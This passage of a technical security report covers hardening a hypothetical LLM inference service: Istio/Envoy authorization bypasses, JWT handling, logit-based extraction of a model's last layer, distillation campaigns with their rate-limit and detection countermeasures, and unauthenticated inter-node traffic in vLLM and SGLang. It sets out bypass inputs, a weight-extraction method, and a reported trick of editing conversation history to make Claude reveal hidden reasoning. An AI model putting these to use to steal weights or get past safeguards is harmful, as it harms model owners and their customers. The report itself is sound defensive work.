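|---|---|---|---|
| `NONE` | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `BASE` (default) | `/b` | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `MERGE_SLASHES` | `/b` | `/a/b` | Unchanged |
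| `DECODE_AND_MERGE_SLASHES` | `/b` | `/a/b` | `/a/b` |

The default doesn't merge slashes, so it wouldn't have stopped the request for `/data//secret`. Red Hat's *Updating the path normalization configuration* labels both `NONE` and `BASE` as vulnerable to CVE-2021-31920, the official record of this kind of bypass. If a company doesn't know how its applications read paths, Istio recommends using the strictest setting and testing both requests that should succeed and requests that should fail.

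Exact paths are safer than wildcards even in an allow-list. A rule that let the router call `/v1/*` would also let it load adapters through `/v1/load_lora_adapter`.

An allow-list also depends on whether the program that checks it compares the whole path. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26205* describes a flaw in a plugin that lets Envoy consult Open Policy Agent, the kind of external authorization program a CUSTOM policy can use. The plugin split each path into parts for rules to use, but reduced `//admin/users` to `users`. A rule that allowed `/users` could therefore admit a request that the application treated as `/admin/users`. The flaw affected only companies whose rules used the split path and whose applications tolerated extra slashes. The developers have released a fix, and merging slashes in Envoy is a workaround.

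### Customers behind the router's identity

Mesh identities belong to programs, not people, so every chat request reaches the model server under the router's identity, whether a customer typed it or an attacker inside the application made it up. If the application loads earlier conversations by number without checking who owns them, one customer could have the model summarize another's conversation, and no mesh rule would block the call.

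A request can carry the customer's identity in a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed statement that names the user and usually gives an expiry time. An issuer, such as the company's login service, signs the token, and a sidecar or waypoint can check the signature with the issuer's public keys. The hypothetical company's customers use API keys, so its gateway would have to exchange each key for a token.

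The application and the router then have to copy the token into the requests they send on. According to Istio's *RequestAuthentication*, a proxy that has checked a token doesn't pass it on unless the company turns on a setting for this. The proxy can instead copy single facts from the token, such as a customer number, into ordinary headers. But a header has no signature, so an attacker who controlled the application could write any customer's number in it. The router should therefore receive the token itself:

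```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: RequestAuthentication
metadata:
  name: customer-token
  namespace: inference
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels: {role: router}
  jwtRules:
  - issuer: "https://login.example.com"
    jwksUri: "https://login.example.com/keys"
    forwardOriginalToken: true
```

On its own, this resource rejects forged and expired tokens but accepts a request with no token at all. An attacker could get past it by leaving the token out. The company also needs an authorization policy for the router that demands a token:

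```yaml
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["cluster.local/ns/app/sa/chat"]
        requestPrincipals: ["https://login.example.com/*"]
```

Both fields belong to the same source, so the router accepts only calls that come from the chat application and carry a valid token from the login service. Istio's newest documentation describes another way to require a token, a `REQUIRED` option in the token rule itself.

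With these rules, an attacker who takes over the application can no longer make up customer identities. They can still steal tokens from the requests that pass through it and use them until they expire. A token isn't tied to a single request, so an attacker can use a five-minute token for as many requests as they can send before it expires. The router should also count each customer's requests.

Forwarding tokens also gives attackers more places to steal them. The security blog Insinuator describes CVE-2026-47237 in Kubeflow, a machine learning platform for Kubernetes. Kubeflow gave its users overly broad permissions to edit Istio's configuration, which an attacker with an ordinary account could use to steal other users' tokens and take over their accounts. The company can limit the damage by issuing tokens that expire within minutes and that only the router accepts.

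### Flaws that let requests past the rules

Several flaws in Envoy and Istio in 2025 and 2026 let requests bypass correctly written policies. The most serious for a company that relies on user tokens was CVE-2026-31837, which Istio (2026) rated 8.7 out of 10. When istiod couldn't download an issuer's public keys, it fell back on a default key pair whose private key was publicly known, so anyone could sign tokens that the mesh accepted. The flaw affected policies that specified a `jwksUri`, as the example above does. A network policy that kept istiod from reaching the login service could have caused the download to fail.

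Other flaws involved the names in policies. Istio's `serviceAccounts` field is a shorter alternative to `principals`, and Istio treated a dot in it as a wildcard. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39350* (2026) gives the example of a rule for `cert-manager.io` that also matched an account called `cert-manager-io`. To exploit this, an attacker needed to control an account with a matching name. In version 1.30, Istio fixed a similar bug that affected namespaces and some patterns in `principals`. Istio (2026) reported in June that, in some configurations, Envoy could misread a certificate name containing a zero byte and might then trust the wrong party.

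Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26308* (2026) describes a flaw in rules about headers, in which Envoy joined repeated headers into one value before comparing them. If a DENY rule blocked the value `admin`, a caller could send the header twice, with `user` and `admin`. Envoy would then compare `admin` with `user,admin`, find no match, and not apply the rule. Envoy's *1.39.0 (Pending)* extends the fix to other features that match headers, but conditions written in CEL, a small expression language, still use the joined value.

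Path rules have failed repeatedly. Envoy's *Release v1.32.6* fixed CVE-2025-46821, which let requests bypass rules that used path templates. The latest group of flaws involves path parameters, the optional text after a semicolon in a path. Istio (2026) reports that a request for `/admin;x` could bypass a policy for `/admin` and reach the protected page (CVE-2026-73553), but only if an administrator had configured Envoy to ignore path parameters when choosing a route. Envoy's *1.37.6 (August 26, 2026)* (2026) explains that Envoy can now also remove the parameters before it checks the policy.

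Ambient mode has also had a bug that could make ztunnel handle traffic under the wrong identity. According to Istio, the agent on a node could pair a pod with another pod's network namespace if some other program was inside that namespace when the agent scanned it. Version 1.31 fixed this, along with a bug that made ingress gateways skip waypoints, and therefore their policies, for services spread over several clusters and networks.

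| Flaw | Affected Istio versions | Would it have affected the example rules? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31837, known signing key | 1.27.0–1.27.7, 1.28.0–1.28.4, 1.29.0 | Yes, the token check |
| CVE-2026-26308, repeated headers | Same | No, they don't use headers |
| CVE-2026-39350, dots in names | 1.25.0–1.27.8, 1.28.0–1.28.5, 1.29.0–1.29.1 | No, they use `principals` |
| CVE-2026-73553, path parameters | 1.29.0–1.29.6, 1.30.0–1.30.3 | No, they allow only exact paths |
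| Wrong network namespace | Before 1.31.0 | Yes, in ambient mode |

The rules' simple design would have prevented three of these five bypasses. For the other two, the network policies would still have limited who could connect to the router and the model servers.

Before enforcing a new policy, the company can try it with Istio's experimental dry-run annotation, which shows what the policy would have done but doesn't block anything. Once the policy is in force, the company should test it with forbidden calls after every upgrade, as it does with its network policies. The router's pod should get a 403 error when it calls `/update_weights`, and a request to the router without a token should fail even when it comes from the chat application.

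## Copying a model through permitted queries

Anyone who pays for an account with the hypothetical company can collect the model's answers without breaking any rule described so far. The gateway accepts the customer's valid key, the network policies allow every connection on the way to the model server, the proxies complete genuine handshakes, and the authorization policy lets the router call `/v1/chat/completions`. All of these controls check which program is calling, and the customer's questions always arrive through permitted programs.

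Network policies and mesh rules still help indirectly by forcing every query through the gateway, where the company can count it. To stop the copying itself, the company has to limit what each answer reveals and how many answers one person can collect.

### Computing weights from the answers

Parameter extraction exploits the last step of a language model's calculation. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its last layer turns this vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probability that each token comes next. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, computes 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers.

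Suppose a toy model has three tokens and two hidden numbers. The first two scores equal the hidden numbers, and the third is their sum. Three prompts might produce the scores (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, −2, 3). Someone who sees only the scores can work out that the third is always the sum of the others, so the model must have two hidden numbers. The same reasoning works for a real model:

```
z(p) = W · g(p)      g(p): the h hidden numbers for prompt p
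                     W:    the last layer, with l rows and h columns
                     z(p): the l scores, one per token

Q = [z(p1) ... z(pn)] = W · [g(p1) ... g(pn)]

rank(Q) ≤ h
```

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. Q can't have a higher rank than W, which has only h columns. As the attacker adds prompts, the rank of Q grows until it reaches h, which reveals the size of the hidden vector.

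Computers round numbers, so in practice the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to Q. The contributions drop sharply after the first h. The same calculation yields the last layer up to a linear transformation, W · G for some h × h matrix G. The attacker can't determine G from the scores, because a model with the last layer W · G and the hidden vectors G⁻¹ · g(p) would produce the same scores.

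Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They first tested the method on six open models and, for five of them, found the hidden size to within one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions. Commercial services didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the top five tokens, but let callers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used this bias to bring other tokens into the top five and reconstructed the full list of scores over many requests. OpenAI gave them permission to test five of its models.

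| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. To protect the weights, the researchers computed the last layer only for the first two models.

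The last layer of LLaMA 65B has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), only 0.4% of the model's total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the nonlinear layers beneath the last one, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. According to Carlini and colleagues, the attack costs about ten times as much if callers can't set biases and see log probabilities in the same request. Hiding the log probabilities isn't enough, because an attacker who can still set biases can infer the scores from which token the model picks. The best method for doing this needed 3.7 requests per score instead of 0.25. Replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens would have prevented the attack.

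Later work has refined the method but hasn't come close to copying a whole model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how to narrow the unknown matrix G to an orthogonal one, which leaves about half as many unknown numbers. It also shows that the scores can reveal the width of a bottleneck one layer deeper, though not its weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, notes that an outsider can use the same structure in the scores to detect when a provider has updated its model. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing the scores slightly so that an attacker can't estimate the rank but the model stays useful.

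The hypothetical company can more easily leave biases and log probabilities out, because its chat service doesn't need to offer them and the application writes its own requests. The router should also remove both fields, because an attacker who took over the application could put them back, and a mesh rule that checks only the path would let the request through.

### Training an imitation

Distillation needs only the text of a model's answers, and an imitator can discard the poor ones before training a copy on the rest. Prompts that make the model explain its reasoning are especially valuable, because the copy then learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. The imitator can also have the original model grade the copy's work and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

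The most detailed account of distillation by competitors is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
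| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

These figures average about 670 exchanges per account. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). Spread over 30 days, 670 exchanges is about 22 a day, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy customer. Some accounts must have been much more active, since Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, which averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

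The companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

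OpenAI made similar accusations in a February 12 letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI said Chinese firms were using third-party routers to get around its access restrictions and had moved beyond copying reasoning to pipelines that combine generated data, large-scale cleaning and reinforcement-style training. Google has also reported or detected such efforts, according to Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026).

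In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory about the distillation of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named and says the six have together extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, though R1 came out early that year.

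### What the imitator gains

A distilled model has its own weights. The imitator has to supply and pay for a model to train, and the result resembles the original mainly in the areas that the prompts covered. When the owner releases a better version, the imitator must start collecting responses again, as MiniMax did. Someone who copies the original weights gets everything the model can do, including things they never thought to ask about. They can also distill their copy on their own machines, where no gateway counts the requests.

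Researchers disagree about how closely an imitation can match the original. *From Models to Services* cites an earlier finding that imitations mostly learn a model's style and rarely its knowledge or abilities. But *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) points out that models distilled from strong reasoning models can do well on mathematics and coding tests at a fraction of the usual training cost. Klein called the Chinese companies' gains "substantial", though Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely.

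DeepSeek is a difficult case for both views. Sokhansanj notes that it had far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two companies did, yet its models are among China's most powerful. So distillation from Claude may have contributed little to them. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it found, and the agencies say DeepSeek also distilled models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Anthropic is also concerned that imitations probably won't keep the original model's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.AI (Zhipu) extracted hacking abilities from American models for its GLM-5.3. A US government center had assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable model with downloadable weights for cyberattacks.

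### Theft or competition

The US agencies describe distillation as the extraction of proprietary capabilities, and a bill before the House of Representatives is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is the wrong word, because a distiller never breaks in and never obtains the weights or the code. He goes through the laws that might apply:

- Copyright doesn't cover a model's answers unless a human contributed enough to them, and distillation doesn't copy the software.
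- Patents are a poor fit, and the AI companies haven't claimed that distillation infringes any.
- Trade secret law protects information that its owner tries to keep secret, while anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.
- The main US law against hacking generally doesn't treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime. It might apply to someone who uses false accounts to return after a ban.

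Distillation is also common among American companies. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill each other's models. Computer Weekly points out that the companies now complaining of theft have been widely accused of training on other people's data without permission. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique but objects to competitors using fraudulent accounts to acquire quickly and cheaply what others spent years developing.

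Sokhansanj's July argument about trade secrets has become weaker. He conceded that the case would be different if distillers could obtain complete reasoning that the provider doesn't publish, but he saw no evidence that they could. Anthropic's later help page, *Preserved thinking*, says that users could get Claude to reveal its encrypted reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation, and that distillers commonly make such edits. Encrypted reasoning looks much more like a secret than an ordinary answer does. The hypothetical company would have a stronger claim if it hid its model's reasoning and banned the accounts that tried to extract it.

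### What a rate limit concedes

Rate limits are the simplest control, but they apply to accounts rather than people. Suppose the company allows each account 100 answers a day and an average answer has 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words.

| | One account | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per day | 100 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per day | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Tokens in 30 days | 3 million | 3 billion |
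| Time to collect 3.4 million answers, as Moonshot did | 93 years | 34 days |

A limit of 100 answers a day per account makes distillation through a single account impractical, but it barely slows a thief with a thousand accounts. With 24,000 accounts, the thief could collect 16 million answers in a week. Reducing the limit to 10 answers a day would force the thief to open ten times as many accounts to collect answers at the same rate, but it would also drive away many paying customers.

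A query limit should count tokens as well as requests, because a thief could otherwise ask for very long answers or put many questions into one request. It should also apply to each customer rather than each API key, because a customer with ten keys would otherwise get ten times the intended allowance.

New accounts can start with a lower limit that rises as they build a history of payment and normal use. This reduces how much each fraudulent account can extract in its first weeks, before the company knows whether to trust it. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts in its education, security research and startup programs, which distillers exploited most. Better verification makes each new account more expensive, but it doesn't stop thieves from buying access through a reseller or stealing a real customer's key.

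### Making the answers less useful

Many providers now restrict log probabilities, and some also withhold the model's reasoning. According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning.

Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and returns it to the customer's program, which sends it back with the next message. The service now checks that the earlier conversation hasn't changed. Anthropic first applied this check to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because abuse was most concentrated among new accounts, and then to every account that uses its newest models. On several models, only the account that received a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can send it back, so someone distilling a model can't easily move transcripts to a new account after a ban.

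A provider can also alter its model's answers so that they remain useful to read but make poor training material. Libon and colleagues tested one such method, antidistillation sampling, which steers the model toward words that should harm an imitation trained on them. In the settings they examined, it reduces the imitation's accuracy by about 40% and the original's by 20%. They trained a small model on answers to 5,231 school mathematics problems and found that the altered answers often contained repetitive passages. Deleting these passages before training made the imitation significantly more accurate and required no extra queries.

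Few companies could accept a 20% loss of accuracy for all their customers. The US agencies instead recommend subtly changing the answers only for suspected distillers. This protects most customers, but any customer the company wrongly suspects gets worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also warn that distillers already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

### Finding accounts that belong together

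A single prompt asking for a careful data analysis looks harmless. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic used details of the requests to trace some of them to particular researchers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* says this reduction is in reasoning tokens, and that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Tribune describes three kinds of measure: controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to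 extract reasoning, and penalties such as bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

This is the best evidence that controls on queries can work, though Anthropic can measure only the distillation it detects. The figure is also weak evidence about ordinary answers, which distillers can still collect. The classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that rate applied to each request, a service with a million legitimate requests a day would block fewer than 1,000 of them. Anthropic also turned away significant revenue, which might be harder for a smaller company.

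The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. They also urge model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they find, because distillers spread their requests across several providers.

### What the gateway has to record

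The company can find these patterns only if its gateway logs the right information. The queries and answers that Guo and Tomlinson advise logging aren't enough on their own to show that a thousand accounts belong to one person.

| Sign of distillation | What the gateway needs to log |
|---|---|
| A new account uses its full allowance at once | Account number, creation date, time and tokens of each request |
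| Usage doesn't fit the subscription | Subscription type and total tokens per customer |
| Several accounts act together | Network address, client software, exact times and an identifier for the payment method |
| Many accounts send variations of one prompt | The prompt, or a numerical summary that allows comparison |
| Someone tries to extract reasoning or scores | The answer and the request's original settings |
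| A banned customer returns | The identifiers of closed accounts |

The gateway should record the settings in the customer's request before the application writes its own request, because the application discards fields such as the token bias. A customer who keeps sending that field reveals what they are trying to do, even though the field has no effect. The log should contain an account number instead of the customer's key, so that someone who steals the log can't use it to query the model.

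Campaigns can last for months, so a company that deletes its logs after a week would miss most of the pattern. But keeping private conversations for months is also risky. The company could delete the full text earlier and keep the token counts, account links and numerical summaries for longer, but it would then have less evidence to prove what someone had collected.

The company should also compare the number of requests that the gateway forwards with the number that the model servers answer. Apart from retries and the company's own tests, the two numbers should match. If the model servers answer 50,000 more requests than the gateway forwarded, someone may be querying them from inside the cluster, where no customer limit applies.

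## Traffic between the machines that run one model

A customer's question to the hypothetical company's model servers is a few kilobytes of text, but the two nodes that share the model may exchange many gigabytes to answer it. Most of that traffic takes a route that neither network policies nor the service mesh covers. An attacker who can read it could recover customers' prompts and, at certain moments, the weights. Injecting traffic may also let an attacker use one node to take over the other, which matters because each node holds only half of the model.

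### What the nodes send each other

Partial results can make up most of the traffic. If the company splits every layer of the model across both nodes, each node computes part of the layer's output, and the two have to add their parts together before either can start the next layer.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B is a good basis for an estimate, since its weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, lists its dimensions: 126 layers, each with 128 attention heads of size 128, which gives a hidden vector of 16,384 numbers. If the nodes combine their results twice per layer, each node sends roughly this much:

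```
one partial result    16,384 numbers × 2 bytes     ≈ 33 kilobytes
one token             33 KB × 2 × 126 layers       ≈ 8.3 megabytes
10,000-token prompt   8.3 MB × 10,000              ≈ 83 gigabytes
```

*Inference economics of language models* (2025) counts four exchanges per layer in a more complex split. The company could also put the first half of the layers on one node and the second half on the other. The first node would then send only one hidden vector per token, or about 330 megabytes for the same prompt. But each node would be idle while the other worked unless it had other requests to process.

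The key-value cache is the next largest item. For every token it reads, the model saves numbers called keys and values, which it uses to look back at that token later. If different machines read the prompt and write the answer, as with llm-d's prefill and decode pods, the cache has to move from one to the other. Singh gives its size:

```
bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number
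                = 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2  ≈  0.52 megabytes
```

At 0.52 megabytes per token, a 10,000-token prompt produces a cache of 5.2 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V2 compresses its cache to only 0.07 megabytes per token. *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (2025) estimates that a link of 200 to 400 gigabits per second is fast enough for prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, depending on the Llama model. The machines can also avoid much of the transfer delay. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) notes that the prefill machines produce the cache one layer at a time, so they can send finished layers while computing the rest.

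Control messages coordinate the machines and describe the arrays of numbers that follow. They are much smaller than the arrays and usually travel over ordinary TCP connections.

The weights cross the network when one server loads its copy from another, or when a training machine sends new weights to a running server. For the second case, vLLM has a weight-transfer engine intended for reinforcement learning.

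| Traffic | When it flows | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Partial results, every layer split | For every token | 83 GB each way per 10,000 tokens |
| Partial results, half the layers on each node | For every token | 0.33 GB per 10,000 tokens |
| Key-value cache | Once per request, if prefill and decode are separate | 0.7 to 5.2 GB per 10,000 tokens |
| Control messages | Throughout | Small |
| Weights | At some start-ups and updates | 500 GB per node |

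Customer traffic is tiny in comparison. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 128 NVIDIA H100 accelerators running a model need to receive only about 85 kilobytes of tokens per second.

*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes three attacks that an eavesdropper on these exchanges could use to reconstruct a user's input from a captured key-value cache. It also presents a defense, KV-Cloak, that scrambles the cache reversibly, reportedly with little loss of speed or accuracy. Partial results might also help an eavesdropper compute the weights. Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer, but they could see only the final scores, while an eavesdropper on this link would see values from every layer. Turning these values into a working model would still be a hard research problem, so the more obvious danger is that someone captures the weights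 themselves when they cross the link.

### Why companies keep this traffic off proxies

Companies move most of this data with RDMA, either over InfiniBand, a dedicated network with its own switches, or over Ethernet, using RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that an extension called GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card read and write accelerator memory directly, without copying the data through the host's memory. *Beluga* (2025) describes servers whose RDMA cards provide up to 1.6 terabits per second. At that rate, sending the 83 gigabytes of partial results would take about 0.4 seconds.

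A mesh proxy would have to copy the data back into host memory, encrypt it on the main processor and pass it on. The delay would be an even bigger problem than the processor time. In the example above, the nodes exchange results 252 times for each token (2 × 126), and each exchange has to finish before the calculation can continue. If proxies added only 0.1 milliseconds to each exchange, a 500-token answer would take almost 13 seconds longer.

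RDMA has its own permission system, but it is weak. A program registers a region of memory with the network card and receives a key, which it gives to its partner on another machine. According to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025), anyone with a valid key and the right address can then read or write that memory without further authentication and without involving the processor of the machine that holds it. Software on that machine therefore cannot refuse or record the request.

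### Why network policies and the mesh may miss it

Whether the two controls apply depends on how the traffic travels.

| Traffic | Network policy | Istio sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| TCP on the pod's main interface | Applies | Captures it, except on excluded ports |
| UDP on the pod's main interface | Applies | Doesn't capture it |
| Anything on a second interface | Often doesn't apply | Depends on the setup |
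| Pods on the host network | Usually doesn't apply | The pod has no sidecar |
| RDMA | Doesn't apply | Doesn't capture it |

Network plugins enforce policies in the node's operating system, but an RDMA program sends its requests directly to the network card. As *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out, traffic that bypasses the operating system also bypasses all of its access controls. The two model servers could therefore exchange gigabytes by RDMA even with the company's default-deny policy in force on both. The policy might still block the TCP connection that programs often use to agree on the details of an RDMA session, but that would not stop someone who can learn or guess those details.

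A fast network card often appears in a pod as a second interface, attached by an additional plugin such as Multus. The Kubernetes standard for network policies doesn't specify how policies apply to this second interface, and Amazon's plugin, for example, enforces them only on the main one. This can expose the model's web server as well as the traffic between nodes. If vLLM's web server listens on all interfaces, any pod attached to the second network can call `/update_weights`, even though the policy on the main interface admits only the router.

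Engineers sometimes avoid the second interface by running the model servers on the host network, where a pod shares the node's addresses and network cards. Kubernetes doesn't define how policies affect these pods. In the most common implementation, the plugin ignores them when it matches labels and treats their traffic like any other traffic of the node. The company's `model-server` policy would then have no effect, and every port that vLLM opened would be reachable at the node's address. The router's egress rule would also stop matching, so the chat service would fail until someone allowed the node's address instead. Allowing that address would let the router reach port 8000 on anything else that uses it. The company would also lose mutual TLS and the path rules, because Istio doesn't add sidecars to pods on the host network.

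According to Istio, sidecars capture only TCP even on the main interface, not UDP or ICMP. Administrators can also exclude TCP ports with settings such as `excludeInboundPorts`, and an engineer may well do this for a model server. In sidecar mode, Istio sets up mutual TLS automatically for ports that a Kubernetes service declares, but some of vLLM's internal ports have changed at every start. Connections to these ports can arrive in plaintext, which strict mode refuses. Excluding the ports gets the model running again, but the mesh then neither encrypts those connections nor checks who opened them.

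### A policy for the connections that remain

Control messages still need permission on the ordinary network. The network policies described earlier close the model servers to each other, so the company has to add one more:

```yaml
metadata:
  name: model-server-peers
  namespace: inference
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {role: model-server}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
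    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {role: model-server}
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {role: model-server}
```

The policy names no ports, so it opens all of them between the two servers, but it admits no other pod. If the company can set vLLM's internal ports to fixed numbers, it should list them in the policy. A standard policy can also permit a range of ports if the network plugin supports ranges. Some plugins don't, and they apply the rule only to the first port.

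If the mesh captures these connections, its authorization policy blocks them until the company also adds a rule allowing the model servers' own identity. That rule should cover every port except 8000, so that an attacker on one model server can't call `/update_weights` on the other.

### vLLM's warning and three advisories

vLLM's security guide describes all communication between nodes as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. The warning covers partial results, key-value caches and control messages. Much of the problem comes from PyTorch, which vLLM uses for some of this traffic. PyTorch's distributed functions send messages unencrypted, check no permissions and accept connections from anywhere. One of the services they start, TCPStore, listens on all of a machine's network interfaces by default, even when the whole model runs on a single machine.

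Of three advisories that resulted from these choices, the most severe concerns PyNcclPipe, an optional way to transfer key-value caches in V0, vLLM's older engine. Operators could set a private network address for the service, but OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2026) explains that PyTorch listened on every interface regardless. Anyone who could connect could run code on the server, because the service decoded incoming messages with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. PyTorch's developers said that listening on every interface was intentional, so vLLM added a workaround. GitLab's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) dates the disclosure to May 2025.

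When a model ran on several nodes, vLLM's main node opened a broadcast socket on all network interfaces. OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* (2026) states that any machine with network access could connect to this socket and receive everything the main node sent over it. The socket carried only descriptions of the data, which OSV considers useless to an attacker, and the data traveled separately. But an attacker could slow down or block the model by connecting many times without reading the messages.

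vLLM's developers decided not to fix the remaining flaw, GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025). It also affects the V0 engine, when a model has its layers split over several nodes. The secondary nodes used pickle to decode what the main node sent them, so an attacker who controlled the main node could run code on all the others. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026) adds that an attacker elsewhere on the network might achieve the same by diverting the nodes' traffic. The developers explained that V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and that a fix would require extensive changes, and they advised users to rely on a secure network. For the hypothetical company, this flaw would have removed the small benefit of splitting the weights, since a thief who broke into the main node could have gone on to collect the other half.

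An up-to-date vLLM server has none of these three flaws. The V1 engine doesn't contain the unfixed one, and OSV lists 0.9.2 as the last affected version. But similar flaws keep appearing in SGLang, another popular model server. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published two in March 2026. Both let attackers without credentials run code through SGLang's internal sockets. One is in its multimodal functions (CVE-2026-3059), and the other is in a system that divides input processing between machines (CVE-2026-3060).

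A third followed in July. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes an optional backup system that opened an unauthenticated socket on an external address. The maintainers hadn't responded, and no patch was available at publication. CERT/CC recommended network segmentation and turning off pickle, which SGLang still used by default for internal messages.

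| Flaw | Affected versions | Severity (out of 10) | Status in the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, cache transfer (CVE-2025-47277) | 0.6.5–0.8.4 | 9.8 | Fixed in 0.8.5 |
| vLLM, broadcast socket | 0.5.2–0.8.4 | 7.5 | Fixed in 0.8.5 |
| vLLM, V0 engine (CVE-2025-30165) | 0.5.2–0.9.2 | 8.0 | Developers declined to fix it |
| SGLang, divided input processing (CVE-2026-3060) | 0.5.5–0.5.9 | 9.8 | Fixed in 0.5.10 |
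| SGLang, expert backup (CVE-2026-14890) | Up to 0.5.14 | 9.1 | No patch in July 2026 |

The SGLang severity scores come from *CVE-2026-3060* (2026) and *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), two entries in a database run by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) gives the version range for the July flaw.

vLLM can use Ray to start and coordinate its processes on several machines. According to vLLM's guide, anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on any of its nodes, and Ray's developers regard this as normal behavior. One of vLLM's Ray-based launchers also copies nearly all environment variables from the machine that starts the model to all the others. If the credential for the object store is among them, an attacker can steal it from any of the nodes. The company can list variables that vLLM shouldn't copy, or supply the credential in a file instead.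 It should also turn on Ray's TLS authentication and keep Ray's ports closed to everything except the model servers.

### Measured attacks on RDMA

The attacks on vLLM and SGLang use ordinary TCP connections, which a working network policy can block. In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2021) attacked RDMA itself. They injected packets into other programs' connections, read memory without permission and disrupted service on InfiniBand-type networks. Taranov (2021) counts ten vulnerabilities and six working attacks in that study.

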